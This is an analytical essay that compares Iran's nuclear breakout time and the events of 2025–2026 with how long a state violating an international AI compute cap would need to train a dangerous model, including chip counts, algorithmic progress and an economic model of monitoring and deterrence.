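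Even at known sites, hardly any warning time remained. The Washington Institute estimated in 2015 that the IAEA would take about two weeks at worst to detect an unconcealed violation. That would leave more than 11 months of warning if breakout took 12 months. Once breakout time fell below a week, Iran could have had the material for a bomb before the IAEA detected the violation, although frequent inspections made such a long delay unlikely.

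### The strikes and the snapback of 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its non-proliferation obligations because Iran had never explained the uranium traces. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Neither US intelligence nor the IAEA had publicly reported a dash for a bomb. Grossi later said his agency had no information at the time about a structured programme to build a weapon.

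The short breakout time probably explains why military action seemed urgent better than the board's finding does, since the finding concerned old traces. A government that waited for proof of a dash for a bomb might have had no time left to stop it. The Arms Control Association had feared this reasoning in 2020.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says that before the strikes US intelligence agencies thought Iran could enrich the uranium and build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards they thought it would take nine months to a year. By these estimates, the 12-day war added roughly six months. The estimates include the time needed to build the weapon, so they are not comparable with the breakout estimates in the table.

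Before the attacks, Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA believed that about half of it was in tunnels at Isfahan. Nobody has shown that the attacks destroyed the uranium, although President Trump said that they had "obliterated" the programme.

The attacks also ended most inspections. In late June, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran cited safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). In early September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo to resume visits to undamaged sites.

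That arrangement lasted only weeks. Britain, France and Germany had triggered snapback in August, and UN sanctions returned in September, more than six years after Iran first exceeded the limits. According to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, the three countries acted because Iran had not entered direct talks with the United States, resumed full cooperation with inspectors or accounted for its 60% uranium. The sanctions froze Iranian assets abroad and halted arms deals. Iran then stopped implementing the Cairo agreement.

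The bombing came before the Europeans reimposed UN sanctions. The reasons they gave were mostly about what Iran did after the attacks, and much less about the enrichment that had used up the year of warning.

### War, talks and missing uranium in 2026

American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 26 February 2026 without reaching a deal. The next day the IAEA told its members that it could not state the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and fighting lasted until a truce in early April.

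US intelligence agencies did not change their estimate of nine months to a year. American attacks had concentrated on Iran's conventional forces, leadership and arms industry, though Israel hit some nuclear sites. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst, told Reuters that the uranium was probably too deep underground for American munitions to reach. Others thought the attacks might have set Iran back further than the estimate implied. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that Iran had lost the air defences it would need to protect a dash for a bomb, and David Albright, a former inspector, said that Israel's killing of scientists had made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work.

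In June the two governments agreed on a memorandum that gave them 60 days, extendable by consent, to reach a final settlement. *Iran releases 14-point draft agreement outlining US deal* (Sio, 2026) reproduces Iran's version, in which the stored uranium would at minimum be diluted on site under IAEA supervision. No settlement followed. In July Trump said that the United States would bomb Pickaxe Mountain, a suspected nuclear site (*Trump says U.S. will bomb Pickaxe Mountain*, The Spokesman-Review, 2026). In late August he said that Washington was not negotiating.

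The IAEA's board voted on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council. It had found Iran in non-compliance 15 months earlier and had put off this step three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). The vote was 23 to 3 with eight abstentions, and Russia and China were again opposed. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) called Council action unlikely because both countries hold a veto. Snapback was designed to avoid such a veto, but the Europeans had already used it.

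In November the IAEA still could not locate the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, or another 8,600 kg enriched to lower levels. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported that inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant in the previous three months, and that the United States was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss 2026) describes an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day and they have never seen the plant.

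Iran has ruled out sending its uranium abroad. In late November Trump again threatened Pickaxe Mountain, but said the United States had seen no real activity there. Qatar and Pakistan were still passing proposals to Tehran, according to *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume* (Rai, 2026).

The current breakout time is therefore unknown. In its October 2026 update, the Congressional Research Service cites no official figure later than May 2025, and notes that American and Iranian officials both say enrichment has not resumed. If Iran can reach its 60% uranium and has one working group of 170 advanced centrifuges, the separative work formula gives about three weeks to enrich enough uranium for a first bomb. If it has lost either, breakout could take many months. The strikes probably lengthened the breakout time but also made a breakout harder to detect, so it is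 unclear whether other states now have more warning than in May 2025.

### Whether the year was ever worth a year

The record up to 2019 supports the view that the standard worked while the parties kept to it and failed for political rather than technical reasons. Iran stayed about a year from having enough material for a bomb, inspectors could confirm this, and the breaches began only after the United States had left the deal and restored sanctions. However, that year of warning was due to start shrinking in January 2026 even if everyone kept the deal.

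After the American withdrawal, other states had much more than a year to act. Breakout time took about two years to fall to between three and six months, and nearly four to fall to a week. A harsher reading, that a margin one party can end by leaving was never worth a year, is therefore wrong if taken literally. Governments knew what was happening throughout, but they disagreed about whether to punish Iran, bargain with it or wait, and it isn't clear that more warning would have settled the disagreement.

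But the harsher reading is right about a real weakness in the standard. The 12 months applied to a state that was within its uranium and centrifuge limits when it began to race. Iran exceeded those limits openly, and no single step looked like the start of a race. Hayden and colleagues had been right to expect small steps, although Iran announced most of them. By June 2020 at least half of the 12 months was gone, and none of the powers had treated this as the emergency for which they had wanted a year's warning.

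A compute cap could fail in the same way if a government openly added unmonitored chips a few thousand at a time. An agreement could guard against this by tying responses to the estimated breakout time, so that a fall from 12 months to nine, say, would trigger them even if nobody had started a forbidden training run. That would help less if the first party to leave were the main enforcer, as the United States was in Iran's case. The remaining parties would then have to persuade one another to keep their limits without being able to offer what the departing government had promised.

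## How long a violator of a compute cap would need

Published estimates of how long a violator would need range from about six months to more than a decade, mainly because they describe different violators trying to reach different levels of capability. The length of the training run itself is the number of FLOP needed to train a dangerous model divided by the number the violator's chips perform each second, but nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous model would take. The run is also only the last part of the work.

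### The run-time formula

run time = FLOP needed / (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share used)

The share used is always below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

Suppose, for illustration, that training a dangerous model takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This is 500 times the ceiling in the MIRI draft and 25 times the figure that *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, gives for OpenAI's GPT-4. Suppose also that the violator has H100s, each performing 10^15 FLOP a second, and that training uses 40% of this speed. Then 500,000 chips perform 2 × 10^20 useful FLOP a second and finish in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. With 100,000 chips the run takes 145 days, and with 10,000 it takes about four years.

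A chip's speed depends on how precisely it represents numbers. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* rates an H100 at about 15,800 units of total processing performance, which is trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bits in each number. That equals 988 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, about the 10^15 assumed here, and twice as many with 8-bit numbers. The calculation by Scher and colleagues for a cluster of 16 H100s is consistent with chips running at half their 8-bit speed. At that rate, the three runs would take 12 days, 58 days and 19 months. The choice of number format and efficiency alone therefore changes the answer by a factor of 2.5, which is larger than the gap between the disputed estimates of the output of Iran's centrifuges.

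### Limits on runs and limits on chips

Run time is inversely proportional to the number of chips, so a violator with a tenth of the chips needs ten times as long. The legal ceiling on a training run does not affect run time, because it does not slow the chips of a government that has decided to break it.

Figures for China give a sense of how many chips a large country could seize. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's total, which implies around 2 million. If the Chinese government seized all 2 million and could use them on one model, the example run would take a week, or a month with a quarter of them. In the invented case from the first section, governments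 needed three months just to decide on a response.

A cap on run size denies the violator a head start. A permitted run of 10^24 FLOP is 0.2% of the example run, whereas Iran's permitted stock of enriched uranium represented more than a sixth of the work needed for a first bomb. But against an open breakout, this cap alone gives only a few weeks of warning if the large clusters are still intact and the violator already knows how to train the model.

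Limiting chips gives much more time. Under the MIRI draft, the largest cluster allowed outside monitored sites has 16 H100s, which would need nearly 2,500 years for the example run. A violator would have to combine 6,250 such clusters to get 100,000 chips. But this limit slows only a covert breakout. For an open run to take four years, a country could have no more than 10,000 chips in total, about 0.5% of what China seems to have now. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so a cap that strict would mean destroying nearly all of them.

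Less drastic limits on supply might still gain a lot of time. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed letting research continue while severely restricting the supply of chips, and guessed that this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Kokotajlo counted the idea among about five plans that could compete with his own.

Any limit on chips also depends on an accurate count. The smuggled chips alone could finish the example run in 50 days on Epoch AI's low estimate, 22 days on its median estimate and nine days on its high estimate. The Chinese government may know about these chips and could then declare them, but American sales records would not show where they are.

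### Work before and after the run

The formula gives the time for one run by a team that already knows which methods and data work. Developers learn this by carrying out many smaller runs first. If these experiments take as many FLOP as the final run, the total time doubles. A state could do some of the experiments before an open breakout. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval under the MIRI draft, and 50,000 runs of about that size would use as much compute as the example run. The draft's restrictions on research would forbid experiments aimed at more capable AI, but to enforce them, inspectors would have to find out what the runs were for.

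The violator also has to bring its chips together. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 10 megawatts, so a cluster of 500,000 needs about 500 megawatts, as much as a sizeable power station produces. Construction and power supply would add the most time to a covert project that starts with chips in warehouses. Six months of assembly would turn the 29-day run into a breakout of about seven months but lengthen the four-year run by only an eighth. In an open breakout, the government would take over working data centres. China may also have less assembly to do than other countries. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a national network, launched in 2022, that pools computing power across the country much like an electricity grid. Distant sites exchange data too slowly to train one model as efficiently as a single cluster, but they could divide the experiments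 among themselves.

Staff might be a tighter limit than chips for a secret project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hundreds to thousands of people are able to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip manufacture. Scher and colleagues think thousands or tens of thousands have the skills for the research they want to restrict. A government could probably staff one project with either estimate, but the sudden absence of several hundred well-known researchers would be hard to explain.

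These steps all lengthen a breakout, but a violator that already has a capable model can skip most of the pre-training. At least seven Chinese developers release highly capable systems with open weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026). The best American models are not available for download, but Lohn (2026) told a US commission on relations with China that China might want to steal model weights, along with algorithms, chips and the unwritten knowledge of how to train a model. He pointed out that China could not even test Anthropic's Mythos without stealing it.

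Post-training needs far less computing power than training a new model from scratch. The MIRI draft limits post-training of an existing model to 10^23 FLOP, which 10,000 hidden H100s would exceed in seven hours. Even a permitted cluster of 16 H100s could reach that limit in 73 days at the efficiency Scher and colleagues use, or in about six months at the efficiency assumed here. Nobody knows whether so little extra training could make a published model dangerous. But Scher and colleagues saw early signs in OpenAI's reasoning models that progress was coming to depend less on very large training runs.

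AI systems can also do part of the research. This might help a covert project more than an open one, because the covert project has fewer people and more reason to keep their number small. But these systems run on chips that could otherwise be used for training, so a small hidden stock of chips limits this help as well.

### Why Plan A's covert project takes more than a decade

*Introducing Plan A* estimates that a country hiding 1.5% of the chips would need a decade or more to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating pace. This seems at first to conflict with the formula. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so 1.5% would be 3 million, enough to finish the example run in five days.

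A reader on a discussion forum raised much the same objection. The reader expected superintelligence in 2031 if there were no deal, though the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* puts it in 2030. The reader also put the start of full monitoring in early 2030, and understood that the hidden project succeeds only around 2044 in the branch of the scenario where China cheats. The reader asked why a covert project should need more than ten years to do one year's work.

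One of the authors replied that computing power drives progress and the covert project has very little of it. In that branch, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while roughly half of the 200 million H100-equivalents that existed before the deal worked on AI research and development. The plan's estimate therefore covers all the research between the permitted models and superintelligence, while the formula gives only the time for a final run whose recipe is known.

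If research slows in proportion to computing power, a project with 500,000 chips would need roughly 200 years to do what 100 million chips do in one. Research probably slows less than that, because the project still has its researchers and their ideas. Gan (2026) assumes in *Agreements Have a Clock* that quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles its pace. By that rule, the same work would take 14 years, about as long as the delay in the scenario.

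The table applies both rules to hidden projects of three sizes. The middle size, 1.5 million chips, is the authors' median estimate of what China could divert, before allowing for the chance of detection. Their 80% confidence range is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, for a competent effort that began a year before the deal.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million | Example run | One year's research, Gan's rule | One year's research, in proportion |
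|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 29 days | 14 years | 200 years |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 10 days | 8 years | 67 years |
| 3 million | 1.5% | 5 days | 6 years | 33 years |

Plan A based its estimate on a more detailed model of AI progress than the one used here. But the table suggests that "more than a decade" is plausible for a small hidden project and less certain for one with the full 1.5%. If two years of research remained when the deal began, all the research figures would double. If the deal began only after AI had taken over much of the programming, less work would remain and the figures would shrink. One Plan A author admits that covert projects would then be much more worrying.

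The same rule also implies that open breakout would take longer than the few weeks of the training run. A country with 20 million chips, a tenth of the total in the scenario, would need a little over two years for the remaining research if it used them all. A country with half the total would need one year. A cap on the size of training runs would not lengthen either period.

### What the critics doubt

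Much of the criticism of the decade estimate concerns ideas, which spread more easily than chips. Under Plan A, companies must publish their research, so a covert project would learn of new methods as soon as anyone else. Plan A concedes this and therefore aims for progress to come mainly from larger computers. It would steer companies away from discoveries that anyone can copy, such as a new model design, and towards methods that work only with huge amounts of computing power or large libraries of training exercises.

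A breakthrough could make the time needed shorter than estimated. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks that researchers will probably find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another notes that, by a common estimate, a human brain performs about as many operations a second as one H100. If a machine could learn as efficiently as a brain, hundreds of thousands of hidden chips would be far more than enough. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one of the plan's authors replied that sudden improvements of this kind, made with a small fraction of the leading laboratories' computing power, have been rare. People have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success. But the estimate covers a decade or more, and a rare breakthrough is much more likely over that period than over one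 or two years.

Critics also ask why the covert project would not use the AI that the deal permits, since legal models in the scenario match the best human experts by the mid-2030s. *Introducing Plan A* argues that monitors would notice anyone using these models for forbidden research. Stealing the models would also be difficult, because the paper describes data centres with connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades, and guards who search people for storage devices. These protections would work against spies and dishonest staff, but not against a government that openly seized a data centre on its own territory, because it would have the chips and the weights in the same building.

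In a reply to critics, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* puts the covert project's computing power at about a thirtieth of what the leading laboratories had before the deal. The authors give such a project about a 10% chance of producing AI better than top human experts, undetected, before 2040. This figure reflects both slow progress and the risk of discovery, so it cannot be converted into a breakout time. They give the deal about a 50% chance of dissolving or weakening badly before 2040. By their estimates, the agreement is therefore less likely to fail through a covert project, with its long breakout, than through collapse or serious weakening. Tom Davidson worries that if the rules collapsed, companies or governments could quickly turn to frontier research with the computing power that the plan keeps away from it, which he compares to dry tinder.

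Some of the disagreement is about what a violator has to achieve. In a summary of an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox write that a project with smuggled chips could not keep pace with the legal ones. That is a good argument if the danger is military advantage, since a rival with a hundred times the computing power can stay ahead. It is weaker if, as MIRI believes, a single uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, because a project that finishes late is still dangerous. A state with 100,000 hidden chips would gain little advantage in Plan A's world of abundant computing power, but might gain a great deal if all other states had destroyed their chips.

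### A target instead of an estimate

The advocate who proposed a pause modelled on the Iran deal aimed for a violator to need two to three years to reach dangerous capability. The proposal defines this as AI that can develop itself further without people, or that can help someone attack humans with a biological weapon.

The advocate sets a target of three years because AI progress is harder to predict than enrichment, and would rather aim at three years and get one than aim at one and get four months. The one year is meant to give slow institutions time to react. The advocate says that many organisations hold their most important meetings only once a year. Like the twelve months for Iran, the one-year figure was not calculated, as the advocate more or less admits by calling any threshold arbitrary.

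Governments could reach the target by permitting weaker models, fewer chips, or some of both. The advocate suggests that a pause allowing models up to GPT-6 might give the same breakout time as one allowing only models up to the weaker Claude Fable 5.0 but twice as many chips per developer. Negotiators of the Iran deal could similarly trade uranium against centrifuges, but they had a formula for the exchange.

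The advocate believes that at current speed, developers are only one to two years from AI that improves itself without people, and that open models are six to eight months behind the best closed ones. To turn one year into three, an agreement would have to slow a violator to a third of today's pace. By Gan's rule, that means leaving it with a ninth of the computing power for research. An agreement could instead move the starting point back by destroying the weights of the strongest models. The advocate would destroy at least those of GPT-6 and Anthropic's most advanced models, but this cannot set anyone back further than the best model that people have already downloaded.

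The safety margin also looks thin. It allows for a threefold error in the estimated size of a dangerous training run, but guesses about that size differ by much more.

### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

Some of the shorter published figures are for catch-up time, the time a follower needs to reach the level where a leader stopped. Scher and colleagues write that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next country might take a couple of years if the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt on others. They add that nobody knows how long it would take to go from the present frontier to superintelligence.

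Gan assumes that a national rival six months behind the leader would need 12 months to catch up. The rival would need longer than six months because it learns much of what it knows from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. Gan takes the 12 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and describes the numbers as a scenario, so they don't independently confirm that a year is about right.

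Catching up does not necessarily make a rival dangerous, since the leader presumably halted at a level it considered safe. In an agreement between equals, both sides may already be at that level, so catch-up time is zero. The relevant time is then how long either side would need to advance from that level to a dangerous one.

| Estimate | Violator | What it reaches | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time formula | Has 500,000 H100s and knows the recipe | End of a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 29 days |
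| Scher and colleagues | Nearest Chinese company | Level of a halted United States | about 6 months |
| Gan | National rival six months behind | Level of the halted leader | 12 months |
| Pause advocate's target | Skilled team within the agreed limits | Self-improving AI or help with biological attacks | 2 to 3 years |
| *Introducing Plan A* | State hiding 1.5% of chips | Intelligence explosion | more than 10 years |
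| Scher and colleagues | State without chips or a supply chain | Infrastructure for superintelligence | 10 years or more |

The estimates are mostly compatible because they measure the time to different milestones. A state can be weeks from finishing a training run, a year from matching a rival and a decade from superintelligence. The shorter estimates are a better guide to open breakout by a country with a large AI industry, because both estimates of a decade assume that the violator has almost no chips. That is true only if it is violating the cap secretly or if states have dismantled the hardware.

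### No significant quantity

Kuperman and his critics disagreed about how much uranium a bomb needs, but they had the IAEA's figure of 25 kg as a reference point. AI has no agreed equivalent, and Scher and colleagues say nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities.

Guesses about how much compute a dangerous system would need are far apart. In *AI 2027*, a fictional company uses 10^27 FLOP to train a model that is merely a good commercial product, and is building data centres that could perform 10^28 FLOP in 150 days. A commenter on Plan A estimates that the system that escapes human control in that scenario took 4 × 10^28 FLOP to train, 80 times the example run. But with better methods, a tenth of the example run's compute might be enough.

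| H100s | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP | 4 × 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 17 hours | 7 days | 145 days | 1.6 years |
| 500,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 1.6 years | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 14 days | 145 days | 8 years | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 145 days | 4 years | 79 years | 317 years |

A violator with 100,000 chips could need anywhere from two weeks to three decades to break out, depending on a number that nobody can measure in advance. Studying chips and efficiency more carefully would barely narrow this range.

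Even if somebody found the number of FLOP needed for a dangerous model, it would not stay the same, unlike the separative work needed to enrich uranium for a bomb, which is the same today as in 2015. An older forecasting framework published by Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, multiplies physical computing power by the quality of the software to get "effective compute". Under this framework, one FLOP with the methods of 2025 may be worth ten with those of 2020. A dangerous model would then require a fixed amount of effective compute, and the number of actual FLOP needed to reach it would fall with every improvement in method.

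States could still agree on a figure by convention, as the IAEA did. They would then calculate the same breakout time from the same chip count, and could argue about compliance instead of theory. But the IAEA's 25 kg figure was based on nuclear physics and decades of weapons tests. A figure for AI would be a guess, even if every state agreed to it, and the only way to test it conclusively would be to train the model.

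AI also differs from enrichment in that each advance can speed up the next. The pause advocate expects the last fifth of the way to dangerous capability to go faster than the fifth before it, because better models help to build their successors. In Gan's model, going from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists takes 18 months at full speed, with about 15 months spent on the first half of the way and only three on the second.

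The last steps of uranium enrichment are also quick, but analysts know beforehand how much work they take, and centrifuges don't spin faster as the uranium gets richer. An AI developer's tools do improve along the way, by an amount that outsiders can't easily measure. If an agreement froze development halfway up Gan's climb, a government that broke it openly and had as much computing power as the leader would need about three months to finish, even though half the distance would appear to remain.

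## Why the time shrinks while a cap is in force

Two years after a cap takes effect, the breakout time will probably be shorter than negotiators calculated on the first day, even if every party complies. Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer FLOP, and unless the agreement freezes chip stocks, a violator will also have more chips to train it on. The Iran deal had neither problem in its first ten years, when the work needed for a bomb and the permitted number of centrifuges both stayed the same.

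### Fewer operations and more chips

The example run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes 145 days on 100,000 H100s. If better methods cut the FLOP needed by two-thirds every year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 48 days after one year and in about 16 days after two, and a recount of the chips would not reveal the change.

Chip growth shortens the time further. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026, partly from sales data, that the computing capacity of AI chips had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If a government can seize a fixed share of a stock that grows at this rate, and that share is 100,000 H100s today, then with both effects the run would take 19 days after one year and less than two and a half days after two.

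New chips matter mostly in an open breakout, since a covert project can add chips only by continuing to divert them. Better methods help in both cases.

### How fast methods improve

The threefold rate, from a 2024 study of pre-training led by Anson Ho, is the best-known estimate and one of the lowest. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds the same rate in the falling cost of running open models at a fixed level of performance, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. This is only indirect support, because running a model is different from training one.

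Ho's estimate is now higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites a range from threefold to 60-fold.

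The 60-fold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute any model has needed so far to reach each of several capability levels. At that rate, the compute needed halves every two months. At the other extreme, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only 1.6-fold progress a year when training data and model size stay the same.

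The table applies these rates to the example run. Its last column is for 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. Today, the run would take nearly 2,500 years on that cluster.

| FLOP needed fall each year by a factor of | Estimate | 100,000 H100s after one year | 100,000 H100s after two years | Years until 16 H100s can do the run in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Gundlach | 90 days | 57 days | 17 |
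| 3 | *The Price of Progress* | 48 days | 16 days | 7 |
| 10 | Ho | 14 days | 35 hours | 3.4 |
| 60 | MIRI | 2.4 days | 1 hour | 1.9 |

The estimates differ so much partly because they count different things and partly because the data are poor. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Ho accepts a critic's point that his 2024 study assumed that all laboratories had equally good software, which could have made its estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

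The highest rates probably overstate how quickly the compute needed to train a dangerous model would fall. Some of the measured progress comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for 3% of the compute. But distillation couldn't produce the first dangerous model while a cap holds, because there would be no larger dangerous model to learn from. Distillation can't be the whole explanation, though, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress.

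### Progress under a ban

The cap itself might also slow progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer with an older design, the LSTM, across training runs of different sizes. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000 times.

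If this is right, much of what looked like steady invention came from a few old inventions that help more in larger runs, as the compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also argues that the apparent gains would have been far smaller without the growth in FLOP. A cap that stops legal runs from growing would stop this part of the progress.

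This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a violator that started a very large run would get the full benefit of scale at once, including from methods that looked unremarkable in small legal runs. The evidence is also thin, since the largest experiments used 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the MIRI ceiling.

Researchers also need compute for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the rate of algorithmic progress as depending on experimental compute and on how hard new ideas have become to find, so slower growth in compute means slower progress. The model leaves out researchers' labour and would no longer apply if AI systems could speed up research without more chips.

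*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) takes a catalogue of past innovations and counts the ones that developers could still have found under various limits on compute. On this evidence, a cap alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, because many useful experiments are small.

A ban on the research itself should slow progress more, but nobody seems to have measured by how much, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question to future work. A ban would also have to cover training data. Ho suspects that better data explains much of the recent progress, and a company could improve its data while working on legal models. The lower rates in the table therefore seem more plausible under a well-enforced ban than under a cap alone, but a government planning its response could not rely on them.

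### Catching a leader that has halted

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the effect of chip growth during a pause in which methods do not improve. In the model, one country leads in AI and another is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is what it learns from the leader's work. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month.

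Suppose the leader halts when the gap is G. If the follower's own research covers a per month and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap, the gap shrinks by a + δG a month. With a constant, it reaches zero after

catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Suppose the gap is 60 units and the follower advances by ten a month, eight through diffusion and two through its own research. At that speed it is six months behind. But when the gap falls to 30 units, diffusion adds only four units a month, and near the end the follower advances by little more than the two units from its own research. It therefore takes 12 months to catch up, twice the original lead. The extra time is shorter if the follower learns less from the leader.

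Gan works backwards from his assumed six and 12 months to the amount of diffusion they imply, about 80% of the follower's initial progress. The share would be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured this diffusion.

### The agreement clock

When both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but in Gan's example their computing power keeps doubling every six months, which doubles their research capacity every year. If the follower begins a secret project later in the pause, it starts from the same capability but does its own research faster. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months if the project begins with the pause to 8.61 months if it begins at month 12 and 5.74 at month 24. This time falls more slowly than research capacity grows because extra chips do not speed up diffusion.

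A fixed one-year standard therefore fails. Suppose the parties agree at the outset that finding a breakout within a year is soon enough. If the follower starts a secret project at month 12, it catches up with the leader 8.61 months later. Inspectors who find the project ten months after it starts would meet the standard but be about six weeks too late.

Plan A's pause is meant to last five years. Gan's equations give a catch-up time of little more than a month at the end of such a pause, assuming the same growth in computing power.

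Shorter catch-up times require more monitoring. Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of findings a month that it would produce against a real secret project. The chance of finding the project within a window of w months is

1 − e^(−mw)

so half the window needs twice the monitoring for the same chance. The window here runs from the start of the breach, and includes the time before anyone detects it.

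To find out how much monitoring deters cheating, he assigns each outcome a value in arbitrary units. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and a breakout that nobody answers in time 3.2. A discovered breakout leads to the race. Cheating then does not pay if

m ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) / w = 0.383 / w

Monitoring that produces m findings a month costs each country 27m, and cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each than racing. Neither country will therefore agree to monitoring that produces more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. Catch-up time falls to this critical window at month 18.9. From then on, enough monitoring to deter a breakout costs more than the agreement is worth to the parties.

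| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in months | Findings a month needed | Average months to a finding | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 31 | yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 27 | yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 22 | yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 19 | yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 15 | no |

These dates assume that the leader restarts development as soon as it learns of the breach. If restarting takes two months, catch-up time must be at least 8.89 months, and the last workable date moves earlier, to month 10.9. With the three months of debate in the invented case from the first section, the last workable date would be around month 7.

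An agreement can deter cheating and still give poor warning of it. The average time to a finding is surprisingly long. At the start of the pause, the monitoring that deters a breakout would detect one in time in only 32% of cases. That is enough in the model because a rational government weighs the gamble against the value of cooperation. But a government that cheats anyway would succeed about two times in three. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, far more than the parties would pay for in the example.

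### Rivals that are more alike

A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Because 4.4 months is shorter than the critical window, the agreement could not start. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

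If both countries are at the same level, a secret project puts the cheater ahead at once, so the agreement can work only if a small lead is harmless. If a breakout becomes decisive only after the equivalent of 12 months' progress at full speed, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, but if six months' progress is enough, no agreement is possible at the assumed cost. The more evenly matched the United States and China are when they sign, the less time each would have to react.

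### How far to trust the dates

The finding that warning time shrinks is more reliable than the dates. If computing power grows while the gap stays fixed, a secret project that starts later must take less time to catch up. If AI needs 36 months rather than 18 to go from automating programming to surpassing human scientists, the last workable date moves only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

Other inputs matter much more. If computing power doubled every three months, the date would be month 10.9. Epoch AI reports 2.6-fold annual growth, slower than the fourfold growth in the model. At that rate, the date would probably be a little after month 24. Doubling the cost of monitoring would rule out an agreement from the start.

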